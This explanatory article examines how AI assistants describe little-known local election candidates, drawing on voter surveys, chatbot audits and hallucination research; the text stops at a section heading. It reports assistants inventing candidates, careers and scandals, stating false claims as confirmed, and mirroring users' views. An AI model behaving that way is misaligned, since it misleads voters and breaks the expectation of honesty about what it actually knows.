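# How AI assistants should answer questions about little-known local candidates

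## Why are local candidates hard to look up, and who asks an assistant about them?

Some voters now ask AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini about the people on their ballots. An assistant can draw on an enormous amount of published writing about a presidential candidate, but for someone running for a school board for the first time, there may be only a form at the county election office and a web page the candidate wrote.

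Her contest is a down-ballot race, a race for an office below the most prominent ones on the ballot, such as school board, county clerk, judge or city council. These make up nearly all elections in the United States. The Census Bureau's last published full count of elected officials, for 1992, was 513,200, of whom 493,830 held local office and 542 held federal office. The total has probably not fallen far since then, because the number of local governments has grown from about 85,000 to about 91,000. France has about half a million municipal councillors for a population a fifth the size, but a French voter generally votes for the whole council by choosing one list of names. An American may have to choose a sheriff, an assessor, several judges and the members of three or four boards, one by one, on the same day.

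### The record a newcomer leaves

First-time candidates lack the voting records and public meeting minutes that officeholders have, and most of the available information about them comes from the candidates themselves.

The most dependable source is the ballot filing. The candidate gives her name, her address, the office she seeks and, in a partisan race, her party, and an election official checks that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. The filing therefore establishes who is running and for which office. The address can also help a reader avoid a namesake error, which is attributing to a candidate facts about another person with the same name. The filing contains nothing about policy and almost nothing about the candidate's background. California, for example, lets a candidate put a few words about her occupation under her name on the ballot.

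Campaign finance reports list donors and spending. They can show that a teachers' union or a property developer backed a candidate, but not what the candidate thinks about either. Small campaigns often don't have to disclose even this much. In California, a candidate who expects to raise and spend less than $2,000 in a year can file a short form that names no donors.

Many election offices also print short candidate statements in a voter pamphlet. For local offices in California, the usual limit is 200 words, and the local government may charge the candidate for printing, so a campaign run on a few hundred dollars has good reason to skip it. The office does not vouch for the statement, which shows what the candidate chose to tell voters but is poor evidence that, for example, she managed the budget she says she managed. Campaign pages and social media posts have the same limitation. Pages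 also go out of date, and an account in the candidate's name may belong to somebody else. Questionnaires from newspapers or civic groups such as the League of Women Voters ask every candidate the same questions, which lets voters compare answers, but many candidates don't reply.

That leaves the news story, if there is one. It is often the only item on the list written by someone who asked the candidate questions, but it may be a roundup that gives each of nine candidates a paragraph.

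A public record is thin when it has too few independent and current sources to settle ordinary questions about a candidate. A candidate with a website and forty videos can still have a thin record if all of that material comes from the candidate.

### Why nobody fills it in

Local newspapers used to provide much of the information about local candidates. Northwestern University's Medill School reported in 2025 that almost 40 percent of American local newspapers had disappeared since 2005. It counted 213 counties with no local news source and another 1,524 with only one, with a combined population of about 50 million. The papers that survive have fewer reporters. Muck Rack, a media database company, and the nonprofit Rebuild Local News estimated that year that the country had the equivalent of 8.2 full-time local journalists for every 100,000 residents, down from about 40 in 2002. A paper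 with only two reporters will cover the mayor's race before the library board's.

Candidates who run unopposed leave even less of a public record. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, found that about 70 percent of the roughly 77,000 races it covered in 2024 were uncontested. A candidate without an opponent has little reason to publish a platform, and nobody has much reason to hold a forum or look into her past. She may then run for reelection as an incumbent voters still know very little about.

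*State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, found that many Americans also struggle to determine what information is true, including about the midterm elections of November 2026. Of the 1,036 adults interviewed between July 29 and August 10, 44 percent said that debates between candidates are rarely or never based on factual information. These findings concern elections in general, not local races.

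### What an assistant does with a name

An assistant can answer a question about such a person in two ways. The first is to rely on model memory, which is what the underlying language model can state from training alone. Training adjusts the model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents, and the model tends to retain facts that recur in them. A candidate who filed her papers after the collection closed will not appear in it as a candidate.

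The other way is retrieval, in which the assistant queries a search engine or database and writes its answer from the results. Links beneath an answer usually show that the assistant used retrieval, although individual sentences may still come from memory. Retrieval can find information published after the assistant was trained, but it can't help with news coverage if no reporter has written about the candidate.

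When neither route yields much, one possible result is confabulation, also called hallucination, in which the model produces a specific, plausible statement that has no support in its training data or its sources. A model trained on thousands of school board biographies can easily invent a teaching career and two children in the district for a candidate it has no information about. Another possible result is abstention, in which the assistant declines to assert something for lack of grounds. It can abstain on a whole question or a single claim, so it may report a candidate's party and occupation but decline to state her view on a bond measure.

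An assistant that searches the web can also run into a data void. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018 for a search topic with so little reliable material that whatever somebody publishes fills the results. An obscure candidate's name is a good example. The top result may be her own page or an opponent's attack on her, and the assistant has little to check it against.

This gives an advantage to candidates who publish a lot. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks current tools probably favor candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find (*‘Who should I vote for?’*, a July New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Campaign strategists have reached the same conclusion and begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points.

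### How many voters ask

In 2026 polls, the share of American voters who said they use assistants this way, or expect to, ranged from 8 to 39 percent, though the questions differed between polls.

The lowest and most direct figure comes from *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), a Pew Research Center report. It found that 8 percent of American adults were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults from October 12 to 18, about three weeks before the midterms, and asked what they were doing rather than what they intended to do. According to a Korean analysis of the results, *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* (Lee, 2026), 76 percent of these chatbot users looked for candidates' positions on issues, 71 percent checked whether something they had come across elsewhere was accurate, 65 percent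 looked into candidates' careers and lives, and 40 percent asked for suggestions on how to decide their vote. This means about one American adult in twenty had used a chatbot to look into a candidate's background. The breakdown is based on about 400 respondents, so the percentages are approximate.

Surveys that ask about future use give higher figures. The polling firm Change Research surveyed 1,892 people from May 5 to 10, weighted to represent registered voters, and asked which sources they were likely to use to learn about candidates running in 2026. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15 percent were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot, compared with 57 percent for candidates' websites and 68 percent for news articles. The chatbot figure was 21 percent among voters under 35 and 8 percent among those over 65. But Metaxa and Engler (2026), in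 *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, cite a February poll in which 39 percent of US voters were very or somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about "candidates or elections". Both polls used the same answer scale, and although "elections" also covers questions about where and when to vote, that hardly seems enough to explain a 24-point gap. Perhaps people rate a chatbot lower when they see it listed beside news articles and friends. People's predictions about which sources they will use are a weak guide to what they do, so Pew's October figure deserves more weight.

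Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March survey of 1,000 adults, found that 63 percent were not very or not at all comfortable with using a chatbot to help them decide whom to vote for in the midterms. More than a third were comfortable with it, several times the share that Pew later found using chatbots for any election information.

The figure closest to local politics comes from a British survey by the think tank Demos and the polling company Opinium about the local elections and the Scottish and Welsh parliamentary elections of May 7, 2026. They surveyed 2,005 UK adults online between April 30 and May 6, according to Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation*. One in five had used an AI chatbot or AI search service to find information about these elections, Local Government Lawyer reported, although 49 percent of adults did not trust chatbots for this, the same share as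 distrusted social media. Before the 2024 general election, about one voter in eight had turned to chatbots, according to Britain's AI Security Institute. Use has very likely grown since then, but the two figures can't show by how much, because the newer one also counts AI search.

Including search matters because many people read AI-written answers without opening a chatbot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew's broader survey of 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23, found that about half of American adults use chatbots and about four in ten use them to search for information, while six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results. In the Change Research poll, 62 percent of voters planned to use Google Search to learn about candidates, though Caucus AI notes that it is unclear how many of those searches bring up a summary. Because people who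 read one will "just think they Googled something," as the newsletter Anchor Change puts it, they may not count it as using AI when a pollster calls.

None of the American figures separate races for governor from races for county clerk, so it is unknown how many voters ask about down-ballot candidates. Voters who have described their own use suggest that being able to ask about these candidates is a large part of an assistant's appeal.

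### Four voters and their ballots

Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles County, had dozens of local contests to decide in the June primary. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Taylor photographed the ballot, gave Claude the photo and asked whom to vote for. Claude declined at first because its training steers it away from political questions where an answer could expose bias, regardless of how much it knows about the candidates. When Taylor asked instead for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options, Claude provided voter guides, a description of each race and a recommendation for mayor.

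Rikki Powers, a Democrat in Baltimore, also photographed a ballot and asked Claude for bullet points on each candidate. Powers checked some of the links and filled in the ballot on the spot. This took an hour, compared with about twenty hours for the previous election. The photograph was useful because it gave Claude the full list of names. In an audit by the States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit, ChatGPT had to compile the list itself and gave an incomplete one for nearly 90 percent of the queries about governors' races.

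David Rand, a Cornell University professor who studies how AI persuades people about politics, supplied more evidence. Before a local school board election, he uploaded an hourlong video of a campaign forum and asked which candidates came closest to his values. The assistant could work from what the candidates said in the video, without having to remember them or search for them. Rand then ran the choices past friends who followed local politics more closely, and they endorsed the reasoning. It is hard to think of a better procedure for a race of this size, but it requires a recorded forum and friends who know local politics. It also doesn't solve a problem Rand pointed out, that AI tends to mirror its users and frame candidates' views in terms of the voter's own. And a forum contains only what candidates say about themselves in public.

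The fourth account comes from *Using AI for voting?* (2026), a thread on the Straight Dope message board, where a Californian described using AI to find information on obscure candidates in the same June primary. This voter had left 30 to 40 percent of the races blank in earlier elections, but left only three races blank this time. The voter cross-checked the AI's findings and looked into their sources, and still found the process much quicker than searching without AI.

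All four were satisfied, but that is weak evidence that the answers were right. Voters can fill in more of the ballot because they are better informed or because they are wrongly confident, and an observer can't tell which. In the Times report, Velez would prefer assistants that draw on a curated source, meaning a candidate database or voter guide that an accountable body has compiled and checked. But he also asked what voters would do otherwise, since few of them will spend hours in the county clerk's office. The Californian used to leave such races blank, and still did in the three where too little information turned up, even where a candidate was running unopposed.

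## How often do assistants get local candidates wrong?

No published audit gives an error rate for what assistants say about candidates for school board, county office or city council. The closest evidence is five audits of answers about higher offices, which researchers and journalists ran between 2024 and 2026. Their results range from no factual errors to errors in 60 percent of answers, and much of that range comes from differences in the questions they used and what they counted.

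The audits are more consistent on the kinds of mistakes assistants make. An assistant may put a voter or a candidate in the wrong race, omit a candidate, repeat an outdated fact, confuse a candidate with someone of the same name, or invent something. A voter with a sample ballot can quickly spot an omitted candidate, but has no easy way to tell that an assistant invented a candidate's twenty years on the planning commission.

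### The wrong race

To describe the candidates on someone's ballot, an assistant first has to work out which races are on it. The Washington Post ran the largest test of this. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), it asked popular chatbots for guides to addresses in every US county and analyzed more than 3,000 of the results. The Post wanted the guides to list all the races and candidates, but it published error rates only for the voter's congressional district. The district is sensible to check because every voter has a House race in a midterm year and official maps show the correct answer.

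The chatbots named no district in 48 percent of the guides. When they did name one, it was wrong 22 percent of the time, so about 41 percent of all guides gave the right district and 11 percent gave the wrong one. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that chatbots were getting basic information wrong at rates as high as 48 percent, but that figure is the share of guides with no district. Voters can look up a missing district, but a wrong one may lead them to read about candidates who aren't on their ballot.

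Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ gave the wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they usually gave no district at all. Ranking chatbots by errors alone would therefore favor those that answer least, though ranking by how often they answer would favor guessing. Across all the chatbots, 78 percent of the districts named were correct, which is the figure a voter mostly needs.

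Some of the Post's design is unclear. The article mentions six chatbots but covers products from seven companies, and it gives no model versions. The Post collected just over 3,000 guides, and the country has a little over 3,100 counties, so it probably divided the counties among the chatbots instead of asking each one about all of them. Each chatbot would then have handled about 500 addresses, which is plenty to tell a rate of one in five from a rate of one in twenty, but the chatbots would have been tested on different addresses.

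Some of the wrong districts may come from outdated maps. Texas, California and several other states redrew their congressional maps in 2025, ahead of the usual schedule, so an assistant that relies on older material will put some addresses in their old districts. District lines changed quickly in these states, although Jevin West, who co-founded the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, told the Post that facts such as where to vote and who is running don't change that fast.

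The clearest error the Post found about down-ballot candidates came from Wyoming. Claude wrote "Here's what I can confirm" and then listed Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as opponents for the US Senate. Meier was running for reelection as state treasurer, and Cordova was running for superintendent of public instruction. Because both were candidates in Wyoming, a quick search for either name would seem to support the answer.

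Other guides included contests that did not exist. ChatGPT gave Missouri a Senate race in a year when it had none, and Alexa+ put Chuck Schumer's New York seat on the ballot two years early. The Senate calendar is set years ahead and widely documented. Many school boards also elect only some of their members at a time, but far fewer pages explain which seats are up in a given year.

### Missing and outdated names

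States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), the audit that found many incomplete lists of candidates for governor, had two rounds. In September and October 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's AI how to register to vote in six states and when those states' primary and general elections were. They found verifiable errors in 15 of 216 Google answers (6.9 percent) and 23 of 281 ChatGPT answers (8.2 percent). In January and February 2026, they asked both services a longer list of questions about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania and found no errors in 402 responses.

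The fall to zero is encouraging but weak evidence about candidates. The first round had no questions about them, so there is no earlier figure to compare with. The second round's questions covered only who was running for governor, attorney general and secretary of state, not anyone's record or views. Google also stopped writing summaries for many election questions partway through. At least 79 of the 402 responses were bare lists of links, which contain no claims that could be false.

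The second round did find that ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9 percent of its answers about governors' races, 35.7 percent of those about attorneys general and 28.6 percent of those about secretaries of state. Google's written summaries did so in 44.4 percent of cases for governors' races and 42.9 percent for each of the other two offices.

These percentages are based on very few answers. The breakdowns by platform and by state are both consistent with ChatGPT answering the question about governors 18 times and giving 16 incomplete lists, and Google answering it 9 times and giving 4. If one more of ChatGPT's lists had been complete, its figure would have been more than five points lower. The same reasoning suggests that the researchers checked about 69 written answers about candidates for the three offices. They found no false claims, but with so few answers the true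 error rate could still be as high as about 4 percent.

The lists for the two lower offices were generally more complete than ChatGPT's lists for governor, so the number of candidates probably matters more than how obscure they are. Arizona had at least nine declared candidates for governor, and every written answer about that race was incomplete, compared with 78 percent in Michigan and 44 percent in Pennsylvania. Candidates were also still filing, so the right answer kept changing. States United calls this a structural limitation and not a temporary one, which seems too strong because the list of candidates largely stops changing after the filing deadline. A school board race with three candidates should be easier to list than a governor's race with nine, if somebody has put the names online.

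States United published only rates, without naming the missing candidates. But the candidates missing from an incomplete list are probably the ones with the least coverage, so a voter who relies on the list may never learn they are running.

BBC Wales found the same problem before the May 2026 election to the Welsh Parliament, or Senedd. In *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*, Summer describes how reporters posed as three fictional voters and questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and Grok. As each voter, they asked each chatbot whom to vote for, who was standing locally and how the voting system worked, for a total of 54 opening questions. The BBC did not publish an error rate or the model versions.

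All six chatbots explained the Senedd's new voting system correctly, but they had more trouble with the candidates. In many lists, the names given were correct but some or all of a party's candidates were missing. ChatGPT and Meta AI named people who did not match the real lists, and Copilot put a town in the wrong constituency. For the constituency of Blaenau Gwent Caerffili Rhymni, Gemini listed people who might "usually" appear, including Hefin David, the area's former member, who had died in 2025, and a Plaid Cymru candidate who was running elsewhere. Far more is written to explain a national voting system than to list one constituency's candidates, and the chatbots' answers were better where more material existed.

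Outdated answers tend to favor whoever held the seat before. Google's AI Mode placed one Maryland address in the 5th congressional district instead of the 4th, then said Representative Steny Hoyer was running against a Republican it did not name. Hoyer, a former House majority leader, had announced his retirement in January, and the actual candidates in the 5th were Adrian Boafo and Chris Chaffee. An assistant that misses his retirement could easily miss a county assessor's.

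### Namesakes and inventions

Two of the five audits found false stories about candidates or politicians. For Demos' *Electoral Hallucinations*, researchers asked ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Grok and the companion app Replika questions about three constituencies on a single day in March 2026, before the Scottish Parliament election. A member of the Scottish Parliament has a job roughly comparable to a US state legislator's, so this evidence too is about an office well above a local council.

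Demos found factual errors in 34.1 percent of the answers. It reported asking each service 75 questions, although its percentages for the individual services fit 78. The overall rate is the same either way, because 128 errors in 375 answers and 133 in 390 both come to 34.1 percent. The choice of services matters more, because reliability varied a lot between them. The average gives Replika, a companion app that few voters would turn to for election information, the same weight as ChatGPT.

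The 34.1 percent also includes errors that aren't about candidates. Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* lists the wrong date for election day and wrong information about voter ID among the errors, along with an invented candidate, an invented expenses scandal and an invented nepotism scandal. Each scandal appeared once, so together they account for about half a percent of the nearly 400 answers. A count of errors gives an invented scandal the same weight as a wrong date, even though a voter can correct the date from any official website and may never read anything else about an obscure candidate.

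AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* is the oldest of the five audits and the only one to report namesake errors. It covers the September 2024 elections to the German state parliaments of Thuringia, Saxony and Brandenburg. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, wrote 817 prompts about voting dates, parties, candidates and other topics. It collected 598,717 responses from Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, or more than 700 per prompt.

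About 14 percent of GPT-4o's answers and about 30 percent of GPT-3.5's were inaccurate. Gemini's figure was 45 percent before the first two elections and 60 percent before the third. A manual check suggested that 5 to 10 percent of Copilot's answers contained clear factual errors. Outdated information was a persistent problem, and the models did not always flag it.

AlgorithmWatch also found that models extrapolated too confidently from limited information about some candidates and particularly about the Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht, a party founded only that January. Some answers invented names for the party. Others combined facts about several people who shared a candidate's name, and some turned a little information about a candidate into an invented story or even a scandal. Similar errors are likely for a first-time school board candidate who shares her name with a realtor, a marathon runner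 and someone with a criminal record.

AlgorithmWatch found that many errors recurred across responses. This makes them harder to detect, because a voter who asks again to check may get the same false story and take the repetition for confirmation.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with more capable models, so the 2024 rates should not stand in for current ones. It is less clear whether newer models still extrapolate in the same way. Demos found invented scandals again in 2026, but it tested different services and asked different questions.

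### Why the rates differ so much

The main rates are easier to interpret side by side, because they seem to measure the same thing when a news story quotes them one at a time.

| Audit | Questions about | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaul and Duncan | All races at an address | Wrong congressional district, where a guide named one | 22% |
| States United, 2025 | Registration and election dates | Answers with a false claim | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
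| States United, 2026 | Voting procedures and candidates for three state offices | Answers with a false claim | 0% |
| States United, 2026 | Candidates for governor | Lists missing a declared candidate | 44.4% (Google), 88.9% (ChatGPT) |
| Demos | The Scottish Parliament election | Answers with a factual error | 34.1% |
| AlgorithmWatch, 2024 | German state elections | Inaccurate answers | 5–10% (Copilot) to 60% (Gemini) |

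The error rate can depend more on what counts as an error than on which chatbot is tested. States United's researchers found nothing false in ChatGPT's answers about governors' races but marked nearly nine in ten incomplete. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and found factual errors in nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections. The figure rose to 90 percent when Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

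Longer answers are also more likely to be marked wrong, because most of these audits mark a whole answer wrong if any claim in it is wrong. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, each with an independent 98 percent chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent. About a third of such answers would contain an error, which is close to what Demos found, while an answer with one claim would be wrong only 2 percent of the time. A guide to a long American ballot can easily contain a hundred claims.

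Much of the testing in 2026 covered how to vote rather than whom to vote for. One example is the September audit by de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. Another is the study that McQue (2026) reported for NPR on the eve of the midterms, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned that study, which tested seven chatbots with real voters' questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9 percent of the October answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9 percent had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

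In that study, ChatGPT gave wrong or outdated information on voting questions about one time in ten, although States United had found no errors in its answers eight months earlier. The difference in questions is a more likely explanation than ChatGPT getting worse in between. States United asked short, standard questions about a whole state. Voters tend to ask about their own circumstances, and the right answers to those questions are harder to find.

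Measured error rates can also depend on how auditors reach a model. Many use an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions straight to the model, because it is quicker than typing into an app. The model may then lack the app's instructions, filters and search tools. AlgorithmWatch had to test Gemini through the API because Gemini blocked election questions in the browser. The block was so effective that ordinary users should never have seen the answers behind the 45 and 60 percent figures. Anthropic also objected to the use of the API in the NPR study, in which Claude was wrong on one voting question in three. The researchers replied that they had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar. An API error rate can therefore be badly misleading for one product and about right for another, and only a direct comparison can show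 which.

Refusals also affect the error rate. By the end of AlgorithmWatch's test, Copilot was blocking about 80 percent of the election questions, but only 2 percent on some topics concerning parties or candidates. An error rate calculated only from the questions it answered is therefore based on an unrepresentative sample.

Language models also give different answers to the same question, so a test that asks only once may get an unusually good or bad answer. Products change from day to day too. Aengus Bridgman of McGill University told a parliamentary committee that during Quebec's election campaign in the autumn of 2026, ChatGPT recommended a political party one day and did not recommend one the next (The Canadian Press, *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear*, 2026). Demos tested on one day and would have missed such a change.

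An auditor's blank account may also get different answers from a voter's own, because many assistants now store facts about their users. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, ran 3,000 trials with six models on questions about the midterms, keeping the search results fixed and changing only these stored memories. A memory that the user liked a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. A memory that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points. Hagar didn't measure whether the answers were right, so the effect on accuracy is still unknown. States United tried to compare a blank session with a Google account that had a history of election-skeptic browsing, but Google's change of format spoiled the comparison.

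### How far down the ballot the tests reach

None of these audits gives a figure for any office lower than state attorney general, secretary of state, or a seat in the Scottish Parliament or a German state parliament. NPR's test, which accompanied the study of voting logistics, included races for the New York State Senate and Assembly, but it examined whether chatbots would recommend candidates, not whether they described them correctly. The Post's guides probably contain thousands of statements about county and municipal races. Checking even a few hundred of them would give voters a better idea of how often assistants get local candidates wrong than all the published rates do.

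Nobody has done this because answers about little-known candidates are hard to check. States United could compare a registration deadline with a state website in a minute, but an auditor might have to call a school board candidate to check whether she coached softball for ten years. So little is published about these candidates that an assistant is likely to make errors and the errors are hard to prove, so auditors prefer questions with an official answer.

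To test the effect of obscurity itself, researchers would need to compare candidates for the same office who differ mainly in how much has been written about them. They would ask the same assistant the same questions about each candidate several times, check the answers with the candidates and against the filings, and count blanks separately from errors. AlgorithmWatch's remarks on the new German party and on some candidates come closest to this, but it did not publish separate error rates for well-known and little-known names.

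One reason to expect worse results for local candidates is that generative AI tends to skew its answers about American politics toward the national level, as *The 2026 midterms* (Finn, Bell and colleagues, 2025) found. An assistant that lacks information about a candidate for county commissioner may substitute her party's national platform, which could be quite different from her own positions.

Assistants may also make fewer false claims about very obscure candidates because they say less about them. Eric Apps, a Toronto lawyer, used Claude to prepare for the city's October 2026 election, in a ward where ten people were running for council. He asked for the five candidates leading in the polls and their policies on bike lanes, housing and property taxes. Claude's summary was easy to follow but had little on candidates with less news coverage or a weak online presence, according to The Canadian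 Press' *Why some Ontario voters are turning to AI chatbots* (2026). The gaps he noticed were omissions, not falsehoods. However, his request excluded half the candidates, and nobody checked what Claude wrote about the five it covered. Still, this is one of the few published accounts that concern an actual council race.

Even the 2026 figures are hard to apply to the assistants people use in December. The Post, the BBC and States United tested live products without naming the models behind them, and companies replace those models every few months. States United used the free version of ChatGPT without logging in, so its results may not hold for paying users. After the Post contacted the companies, Amazon paused Alexa's ability to make voter guides, and OpenAI appeared to change how ChatGPT responds to such requests.

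A month after the midterms, no one seems to have published an audit of how assistants handled the final local ballots. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, Stanford researchers plan to compare an election assistant called VoteMate with leading general models on accuracy, neutrality and which questions each will answer.

None of these audits measured whether wrong answers changed anyone's mind. Britain's AI Security Institute found that AI models do not yet appear to be driving belief in misinformation, and it thinks fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. The participants in its study came from one country and used the models in short sessions during one election.

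## Why does an assistant invent details about a person it barely knows?

The model behind an assistant first learns to imitate text, and text about a candidate almost always contains details such as a hometown, an employer and a family. Developers later train it to decline when it lacks information. This training probably works worst for people who are slightly familiar to the model, as many local politicians are.

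The only evidence about causes that involves candidates for office comes from AlgorithmWatch's audit of German state elections. The rest comes from mathematics and from tests that asked models about researchers, basketball players, songs and trivia. Most of those tests had search turned off, so they tested the models' memory.

### Facts that appear only once

Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a base model. Post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and sometimes declines to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved that pretraining leads to errors even if every sentence in the training data is true.

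Kalai and colleagues' proof starts with sorting statements into true and false, which is an easier task than writing. Any base model can do this if one counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that can't separate "she was born in Fresno" from "she was born in Modesto" this way will also sometimes write the wrong one. They showed that the share of errors in what a model writes is at least about twice its error rate at sorting, minus two corrections that are usually small.

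Models sort some kinds of statement very well. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn it from examples. Birthdays don't, because a million other people's birthdays reveal nothing about the next person's. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derived a limit from the singleton rate, which is the share of training statements that answer a question the data answer only once. With at least 99 percent probability,

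error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any of the questions, N is the number of training statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements about where somebody was born, and for 20 million of them, the person's birthplace is stated nowhere else. The singleton rate is 20 percent. If every person could plausibly have come from any of about a thousand towns, the second term of the bound subtracts 0.2 points and the third subtracts 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated base model will give a wrong birthplace at least 18.3 percent of the time. With a million statements instead of 100 million, the third term grows to 11.8 points and the minimum falls to 8 percent, mostly because the proof is weak for small samples. Kalai and colleagues also showed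 that the best calibrated model has an error rate no higher than about the singleton rate, so 20 percent is a good rule of thumb.

The share of facts a model has seen only once affects how often it is wrong because of a pattern Alan Turing noticed. The share of things seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing drawn will be new. One in five of the birthplace statements is about a person no other statement mentions, so roughly one in five new questions from the same source will be about someone the model has never seen. The errors come from those questions, so a model could remember all 20 million birthplaces it saw once and still reach the limit.

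The 20 percent figure could therefore be far too low for local candidates. It is an average over questions that resemble the training data, in which famous people come up often. A voter with a long ballot asks mostly about people who come up rarely or never. If a thousand towns are equally likely, a model that names a birthplace for someone absent from its data will almost always be wrong.

The theorem's assumptions fit some questions about candidates better than others. It assumes that every possible answer is equally likely, that each person's answer is independent of everyone else's, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that the training data contain no errors. Questions about employers violate the first assumption. Many school board candidates have worked in schools, and one hospital may employ a tenth of a small county, so a guess will sometimes be right. The theorem is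 useless for party affiliation. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the second term alone subtracts 200 points, which makes sense because a coin toss between two parties is right half the time.

The calibration condition matters most because developers can change it. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero. If a model's probabilities for the statements above the threshold were too high or too low overall, scaling them would improve its predictions, so training would make that correction. Post-training has no such effect, and GPT-4 was much better calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning than after it. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never invent anything. The theorem therefore explains where confabulation starts,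 but it can't be used to calculate an error rate for ChatGPT or Claude.

An earlier version of the result, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover questions, or "I don't know" as an answer. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier version made two separate claims. One is that a calibrated model must hallucinate if the facts missing from its training data carry enough probability. The other is that it will hallucinate at a rate close to that probability.

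Simulations support the second claim. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) varied the share of facts that appeared only once in a model's training data. As that share grew, hallucination rose roughly linearly from about zero. They then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 percent of the total. This made the model less well calibrated, but in some cases it hallucinated half as much. The improvement was greatest when many facts had appeared only once. That is encouraging for obscure subjects, although the experiments were small and controlled, unlike a commercial model's training data.

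### A biography with blanks to fill in

The theorem predicts that errors will occur, but not what they will be. A model that has to guess a candidate's employer will tend to name one that fits the sentence, rather than one picked at random from all the employers in the country.

Biographies of local candidates usually give the number of years in the district, a profession, a degree, a spouse and children, and some volunteer work. Once a model has written "she earned her bachelor's degree from", a university name has to come next, and the nearest large state university is a likely choice. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completed a sentence in the same way when it ran without the chat format that marks it as an assistant. It had no information about a Michael Batkin, but it continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball".

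The model then predicts each new detail from text that includes the details it has already invented. If it has written that the candidate is a teacher, it becomes more likely to add a master's degree in education or a sentence about her passion for smaller classes. The finished biography is consistent because each part fits what came before, so its consistency is not a sign that it is true, though readers often take it as one.

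Adam Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of his doctoral dissertation. The correct answer was *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, which he finished at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. ChatGPT gave the right university but dated the dissertation to 2002, DeepSeek put it at Harvard in 2005, and Llama put it at MIT in 2007. All three invented a title that would suit a dissertation in machine learning. The details in each answer were plausible, but the three answers disagreed on nearly all of them.

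Asking a model to be careful may not help. In 2024, Daniel Russell, a computer scientist who worked at Google, asked GPT-4 for a 500-word biography of himself and judged it about half correct. He then asked for as much accuracy as possible, with citations, but the second version was no better, and many of its claims were different. A late-2026 model would very likely do better on Russell, about whom a lot has been written.

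Typical guesses are often partly right, which makes the errors harder to catch. Suppose a model guesses five details about a candidate by choosing the most typical value for each, and each guess has a 40 percent chance of being right. On average, two of the five will be correct. If the guesses are independent, all five will be correct only about 1 percent of the time. But a voter who checks a single detail has a 40 percent chance of finding it correct, and may then trust the other four.

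A model that fills gaps in its knowledge with typical details will also make candidates look more alike than they are, and it will misdescribe unusual candidates most. For example, it is more likely to invent a teaching career for a 23-year-old warehouse worker running for a school board than to omit a retired principal's. No audit has measured this for candidates, but it follows from how the model guesses.

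### When a name seems familiar

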